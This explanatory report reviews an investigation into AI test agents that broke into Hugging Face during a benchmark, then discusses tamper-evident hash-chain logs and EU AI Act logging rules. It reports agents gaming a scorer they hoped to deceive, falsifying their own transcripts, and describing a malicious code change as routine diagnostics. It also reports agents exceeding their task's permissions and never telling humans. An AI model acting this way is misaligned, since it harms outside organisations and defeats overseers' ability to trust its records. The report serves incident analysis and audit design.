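Tracing also allowed them to estimate how much was missing. If a message is on the board and no transcript contains the action that posted it, then a transcript is absent or incomplete. The reverse comparison wouldn't work, because someone who starts from the transcripts can't notice the ones that they never received. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the writers. The results changed considerably as OpenAI supplied more data:

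| Visit | Transcripts available | Result of tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Not yet tried; the full copy of the board arrived on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Writers found for 3 of the 15 sampled messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Exact action found for 93 of 100 messages |

After the second visit, OpenAI repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which found many important agents but missed most participants. For the third visit, it used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's address. Without the tracing test, the investigators might unknowingly have published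 conclusions based on less than a third of the evidence.

In the final test, they identified the probable writer of six more messages but not the exact action, and they found neither for one message. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong.) They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. These are reasonable estimates, but 100 messages is a small sample. A result of 93 is compatible with a true figure from about 86% to 97%, and a result of 99 is compatible with one as low as about 95%.

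The transcripts were also incomplete, because OpenAI's test machines sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent events from both the agent's memory and its transcript. The messages on the board survived, and one agent later found messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they discovered the board.

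Other transcripts seem to have stopped too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended. One came from a background program that the agent had started earlier, much like the one in `reset_test_data.sh`.

The test measures coverage of only one message board. The sample wouldn't include agents that shared files through outside services or agents that read the board but never posted. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but judged it a small share of the total.

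### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, it was hard to establish cause and effect. For example, to show that one agent's message led another to join the attack, an investigator needs to know that the message came first.

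The investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by running the `date` command. They then estimated the times of the messages in between from their position in the sequence. If message 200 came at 10:00 and message 260 at 10:30, they would estimate 10:10 for message 220, which is a third of the way between them.

This assumes that every step took the same amount of time. If the agent had started a program at message 210 that ran for 20 minutes, message 220 would really have come at about 10:23.

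To test the method, they hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in long stretches without any, or at the beginning and end of a transcript. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

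A timing error of a few minutes makes no difference to the main events. On the morning of 11 July, for example, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The error could matter when two agents announced the same discovery at nearly the same time.

The two reconstructions broadly agree on timing. In the transcripts, the first agent obtained data from inside Hugging Face at about 04:40 on 11 July. Hugging Face recorded the last action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 2.4 days later. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, reproduces a passage from the company's own report that gives the time inside its infrastructure as roughly two and a half days. Both reconstructions also put the peak of activity on 11 July. This agreement is reassuring because one set of times came from estimates in OpenAI's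 transcripts and the other from logs that Hugging Face gathered.

### Records that agents could change

Some material was missing from the transcripts, and the agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but a more skilful one might leave no trace in the transcript. The investigators' search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

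The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the repository, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators found attempts by agents to delete messages before 13 July but no successful ones, and they had no transcripts from the following week. They think a significant change is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one. A tamper-evident log on a separate system would have let them check.

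Hugging Face's server logs could also help reveal changes to the transcripts. If the servers recorded an intrusion step from an agent at the moment its transcript showed a harmless command, the mismatch would expose the change. The METR and Redwood team used Hugging Face's published timeline for technical details, but worked from data that OpenAI supplied.

### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. It had to infer this from their actions, but the inference was reasonable. The agents were being tested on the benchmark, they broke into a company that might hold the solutions, and they opened datasets whose names suggested a connection to the benchmark.

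The transcripts show a different main reason. Each ExploitGym task, like the capture-the-flag puzzles, requires an agent to obtain a flag, but the agent must do it by exploiting a particular flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the correct flags another way. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They wanted to find out how this scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

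The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer ran a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. An agent could have passed by just submitting the flag. This belief explains much of what the agents did, but nobody could have discovered it from a list of commands.

The investigators had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and label every reason they gave:

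| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

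The AI agent also judged what each agent was mainly after, which was the scorer for around 60% of them and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. Hugging Face's explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. A record of another agent's attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring, so an agent could have wanted it for either reason. The investigators found the two motives hard to separate even when they could read the agents' reasoning.

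They had no time to check these labels carefully. The sample also includes only agents that joined after the attack had begun, and the agents that started it may have had different reasons. The agent that first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials had noticed a restricted dataset on the site that contained records of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark.

Reasons that an agent writes down can also be incomplete or false, as the hint experiments showed. But in this case some of the agents' actions fit their reasoning. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test, and told others to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

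The transcripts also showed that the intrusion involved hundreds of separate agents, which had sent work through the same outside sandbox and shared what they learned. To Hugging Face, they may have looked like a single intruder, and its summary refers to "the agent". About 95% were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human about it, and none in which an agent did so. The search may have missed other agents that considered it. The companies had to discover the incident themselves, which is consistent with no agent having reported it.

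### When an AI has to read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, trace messages, estimate times and write up the results. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold.

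Like Hugging Face, they at first found that safety filters interfered with their analysis of the attacks. OpenAI solved this by giving them a version of the model without its filters, an option Hugging Face didn't have when it was trying to understand an attack on its own systems.

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which gave Wijk and colleagues a second large body of text to read. The reports were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the analysts for much of the rest. They describe several errors that went unnoticed for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

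Other errors were harder to see because they concerned judgement. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it. Both analysts had accepted the attackers' view that agents on the board could give permission.

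GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because some of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Even without deception, a model may rate its own style of reasoning as more convincing than an outsider would.

As with any scanner, having people label a random sample would have given error rates for the twelve searches. A model from another developer could also have reread some of the transcripts, and it would have been less likely to share any bias that GPT-5.6 Sol had towards its own instances. If OpenAI did not want raw chains of thought to leave its offices, it could have run an open model on site, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

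The researchers believe that a careful person with enough time would have made fewer errors than the AI analysts, but they say the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without those analysts. Both claims seem right, and they mean that some findings deserve more confidence than others. The message count comes from simple pattern matching on a saved file. The rough number of attackers comes from a model's labels for a fairly visible behaviour. The findings about motives and honesty depend most on the analysts' judgement.

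### The terms of access

The investigators needed OpenAI's permission to do this work, and OpenAI limited what they could examine. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't question the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover this. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, and its plans to prevent another incident.

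OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. It also withheld details such as how often the test machines reset. On the report's first page, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Their statement is useful because they had seen the removed material, but readers still have to trust their judgement of what was important.

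METR took no payment for the work beyond the free credits. Its researchers still had a reason to be lenient, because they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI wasn't obliged to supply more data after the researchers' first visit, but it invited them back twice and eventually gave them more than four times as many transcripts. The researchers discovered the successful falsifications only on the third visit. The public report would have left these out if the work had ended after two days, as the researchers and OpenAI first planned.

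The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer crime law, and one of his readers replied that intent would be difficult to prove. The transcripts contain the reasons hundreds of agents gave for attacking Hugging Face, but a court would want to know what people at OpenAI knew after the outage of 4 July and why they restarted the tests three days later. Those answers would be in the company's emails, meeting notes and security reports, which the investigators did not set out to examine.

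## Keeping a record that outsiders can check: hash chains and legal duties

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it. Most agent logs can be edited just as easily without anyone noticing. A hash chain can expose such changes if someone outside the operator's control keeps a small piece of it. Some developers already build hash chains into agents. EU law will soon require certain AI systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require this kind of protection.

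### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that a text hasn't changed.

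Hashing each line of a log separately wouldn't be enough, because someone could delete a line together with its hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the earlier records:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. h_0 is a starting value everyone agrees on, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose an agent in the web shop project ran the tests, then the script that resets the test data, then the tests again. Someone later edits record 2 to make it look as if the agent only listed some files with `ls`. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

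| Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `pytest -q`, exit code 1 | `7c1e` | `7c1e` (matches) |
| 2. `./reset_test_data.sh`, exit code 0, edited to `ls`, exit code 0 | `b05a` | `e913` (fails) |
| 3. `pytest -q`, exit code 0 | `42f9` | `1d70` (fails) |

Record 3 fails even though nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2. In a log of 10,000 records, every check after the edit would fail. Some checking programs use the stored hash of record 2 to test record 3, so they report only the first mismatch.

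### Deleting a record and hiding the gap

Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who holds the whole log can recompute them. To hide the script, the holder deletes record 2, computes a new hash from `7c1e` and the text of the second test run's record, and saves the result, say `90d3`, as that record's stored hash. The log now has two records, both checks pass, and there is no sign of a third. The holder could hide an edit in the same way.

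An outside witness can expose this. The operator periodically sends the witness the number of records and the latest hash, which in this example are 3 and `42f9`. If the operator later produces a log with two records that ends in `90d3`, neither value matches. The operator could add a harmless record to restore the count, but the hash would still differ. Once the log has grown to 500 records, a checker can use the count to find record 3, recompute the hash there and compare it with `42f9`.

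The witness never receives the records themselves, so it learns almost nothing about the operator's business. It also can't restore a deleted record or identify which of the first three records changed.

The operator can still rewrite any entry made since the last report to the witness. If reports go out on the hour and the agent runs the script at 14:02, the operator has 58 minutes to remove the entry. On the busiest day at Hugging Face, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so an operator who reported hourly could have rewritten about that many entries before each report.

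A chain with a witness doesn't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. *arcaeon ledger*, the documentation of a small logging project, warns that "a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum". If the agents that falsified parts of their transcripts in July had written to a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false entries.

A hash chain also doesn't show that an entry was complete. The entry for `./reset_test_data.sh` would still leave out everything the script did. If the operator turned the recorder off for an afternoon, the chain would continue from the last record when recording resumed.

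### A recorder for companies that sell agents

Brian Kuan, who previously worked at a company that helps businesses pass security audits, wrote the open-source program halo-record to answer customers who ask what a company's agent did with their data. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the program is about 5,300 lines of Python and can be added to an agent with one line of code. It writes one record for each tool call, model call, data access or approval.

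Each record contains the hash of the previous one. Before hashing a record, the program standardizes details such as the order of the fields, because the same data in a different order would produce a different hash. Anyone can then check the chain without a password or the vendor's permission.

*halo-record*, the project's own description, says that the program stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of a command's original arguments, and claims that this keeps secrets out "by construction". That claim is too strong, since Help Net Security reports that the redaction searches for common patterns, which can miss secrets. An investigator can hash a command from a transcript and check whether it matches the record, but can't recover the command from the hash. The chain is therefore more useful for checking a transcript than for replacing one.

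Claude Code users can connect halo-record through a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point. This hook runs after each tool call, so a command that crashed the computer might leave no record.

The description also claims that a chain held by its operator proves that nobody has edited or reordered the records, but not that they are complete. When Kuan announced the program on Hacker News as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*, commenters asked why the operator couldn't edit a record and recompute the chain. The operator can do this, so a chain without a witness protects only against someone who can't rewrite the whole file.

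One commenter suggested sending customers the records immediately, which would make a separate witness unnecessary. This would work between one vendor and one customer, and the customer would need only the record count and the latest hash. If the vendor signed each count and hash together, neither side could later dispute what the vendor had sent. A neutral witness matters more when an insurer or a court has to rely on the log.

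The same commenter pointed out that a vendor could keep a perfect log of the agreed work and also copy the customer's data some other way, which no hash chain on the agent would detect.

Another commenter noted that no well-known organisation runs a witness, and Kuan agreed that this was a problem. He plans to fund the project by running one himself, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need it. He argues that vendors will accept the scheme because it helps them close deals, but he told Help Net Security that most current users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

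### A draft standard and its answer to erasure requests

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents from different companies. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not approved this one. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version listed it as an individual draft with no responsible area director, the official who would guide it through approval.

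It also has competitors. One IETF draft describes how to link an agent's intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, and another defines a common format for agent conversations. A company that adopts any of these formats now may have to change it later.

Sharif's version of the chain stores the hash of each record in the next one:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))

JCS is the same standard form that halo-record uses, and "hex" means writing the result as letters and digits. Each record includes a link to the one before, so a change still affects everything that follows. But no record comes after the last one to hold its hash, so someone could edit the last record without breaking the chain. A digital signature or an outside witness would solve this.

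The second version adds a rule that before an agent in a high-risk system changes anything outside itself, the recorder must save the decision to allow the action, and then save the result in a second record. A record made after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment first. The recorder could still label a late record as an early one, so an auditor could compare an independent timestamp on the first record with the bank's record of the payment.

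Sharif also recommends that, for agents with a verified identity, a separate program write the log instead of the agent. This makes it harder for an agent to hide its actions. Sharif argues that such a program has no incentive to leave anything out, but a company that runs both the program and the agent might. An appendix recommends that someone other than the agent's operator control a second, append-only copy, which addresses this problem better.

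The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, but deleting a record breaks a hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone". If the customer data in record 2 had to be erased, the tombstone would keep the record's number, its time, its link to record 1 and its original hash, and add the reason for the deletion. The tombstone's own hash wouldn't match the hash stored in record 3, but the saved original hash would, so a checking program could accept the change.

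This has several weaknesses:

- Record 3 holds the hash of the original record, so no hash in the chain protects the tombstone's own text. Someone could later change the stated reason or date.
- An operator could remove an embarrassing record and call it an erasure request. An auditor would see that a record was gone but would need the actual request to know whether the reason was genuine.
- Sharif's instructions for checking a chain say to mark any mismatch as tampering, with no exception for tombstones. Two programs that follow the draft could reach different conclusions about the same log.

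The tombstone may also keep a hash of the erased content. Sharif says nobody can reverse this hash, which is true if the content is long and unpredictable. But someone who knows everything in a record except a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. A company that keeps such a hash may not have fully erased the data.

### What EU law requires

Four provisions of the EU's AI Act directly address logs and human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain uses and products.

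| Provision | Who it mainly applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
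| Article 26(6) | Deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The AI Act's Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor it after sale and in use. It doesn't mention full transcripts, written reasoning, hash chains or witnesses. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

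Articles 19 and 26(6) set the six-month minimum. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The duty covers only logs "under their control". If an agent runs on a customer's computer, the provider may never receive its logs, and then only the deployer would have to keep them. A deployer that relied on Claude Code's local transcripts in a high-risk system would need to extend the 30-day default or save copies elsewhere.

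Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that staying aware of this bias may be difficult in practice. If every prompt carried a warning about automation bias, people might soon click past the warning too.

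Logs can help an auditor test whether oversight works, but they have to include the right events. Sharif's format has an optional field for human interventions. Automation bias is more likely to show up in approvals given too quickly, so the recorder would also need to save the timing of approvals.

### Whether a coding agent is covered

A coding agent that fixes a web shop is not a high-risk system under the Act. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

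Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on whether it uses a terminal. If a company set up Codex to rank job applicants, the resulting system would probably be high-risk, and the company could take on the provider's duties because it had changed the purpose of a general tool. If a developer used Codex to write a separate program that ranks applicants, the program would probably be high-risk but the coding agent would not. The program would then need its own automatic logs, and the transcript of the agent writing it wouldn't count as one of them.

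A coding agent that works on a power station's control software might also count as high-risk, because AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows this category. According to its introduction, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience don't qualify, and most coding agents are systems of this kind.

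The companies that supply the underlying models have separate duties, some of which already apply, but these don't require a log of every coding session. The Act also mostly excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging duties probably wouldn't have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, even if those duties had been in force.

### The new dates and the unfinished standards

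The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in Annex I products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 113 of the amended AI Act applies the new dates to whole sections of the law, including all four provisions in the table. As of October 2026, none of the four is binding yet.

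The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Article 12 requires logging only in general terms, so companies need a standard that specifies what to record. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, so a company should check its current status before citing it in a contract. Following a finished international standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU has published a reference to it as a harmonised European standard. Companies can also consult a guide to record-keeping from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

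Sharif's draft contains several errors, so it is not a safe substitute for reading the law. It still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act fully applies, although its second version appeared after the Omnibus had changed the dates. It wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, and it places the six-month rule there instead of in Article 19. It applies the minimum contents for biometric systems to all high-risk systems. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is what ISO/IEC 5338 covers. A company that used Sharif's compliance checklist could collect data it didn't need and still misunderstand its duties.

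### Actions, reasoning or both

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus report with ten principles for managing AI agents. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One principle, on auditability, is that records should cover an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The principles aren't binding, but this one goes further than Article 12, which refers only to events.

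There is a strong case for including agents' reasoning in the record. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' reasoning showed a motive that their actions alone did not. But a company that uses Claude Code or Codex usually has no raw chain of thought to save, so it would need the provider's help after an incident.

Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. If the provider later released the text, outsiders could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it since the agent wrote it, but they couldn't learn the reasoning from the hash alone.

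A legal duty to save a model's reasoning could also make that reasoning less informative. If companies expected regulators to read it, they would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looked harmless, and such training can hide misconduct without stopping it. The law could reduce this risk by not penalising companies for what the saved reasoning contains, but they might still worry about their reputation.

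In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) review research on explaining agents and conclude that it gives too little attention to what to record and how to verify the record. They propose a standard packet that includes a summary of the plan, tool inputs and outputs, hashes of the evidence, and the rules that applied. This could save an auditor a lot of reading, though Raza and colleagues leave testing it to future work. The packet would need to link to the original records, because the plan summary could repeat a false account of what the agent did.

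### Whether detailed logs should be compulsory

The best reason for a legal duty is that the people an agent harms often don't hold its records. Kuan expects customers to demand logs before they buy, and large customers may succeed. But Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke in, so it had no contract it could use to demand logs. A company that expects its logs to embarrass it also has little reason to keep them voluntarily.

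Records that contain hashes instead of full text are cheap to store. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, before compression. At Sharif's upper figure of 2,000 bytes per record, with two records per action, the 17,613 actions at Hugging Face would take up about 70 MB. Signing a record adds about two milliseconds. Full transcripts take more space, but storage costs less than the staff who manage access, answer erasure requests and investigate problems.

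Privacy is a more serious objection, because the longer companies must keep transcripts, the more data a thief could steal. A company could limit this risk by deleting full transcripts after a fixed period and keeping only the hash chain. If a copy of an old session turned up later, the company could still check it against the chain.

Companies might also collect logs that nobody reads. Such logs are still useful after an incident, but they do little to prevent harm. A report marked "chain verified" could also reassure a customer who doesn't realise that the check doesn't assess whether the agent behaved well.

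Reading a random sample of sessions would help find common problems. Suppose a company reads 100 sessions a year at ten minutes each, which takes about 17 hours. If 1% of sessions contain a serious problem, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only one session in 1,000 contains one, the chance falls to about 10%. The company would therefore also need scanners, as well as alerts for actions such as deleting a database.

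On balance, a duty to keep detailed logs makes sense for agents that can make payments, change live customer data or reach other organisations' systems. For an agent that edits a hobby project on its owner's computer, the loss of privacy would probably outweigh the benefit. The EU's categories depend mainly on the area in which a company uses a system, rather than on what the system can do. A coding agent with full access to a shop's live database can therefore fall outside them, while a system that ranks job applicants but can't change anything is usually covered.
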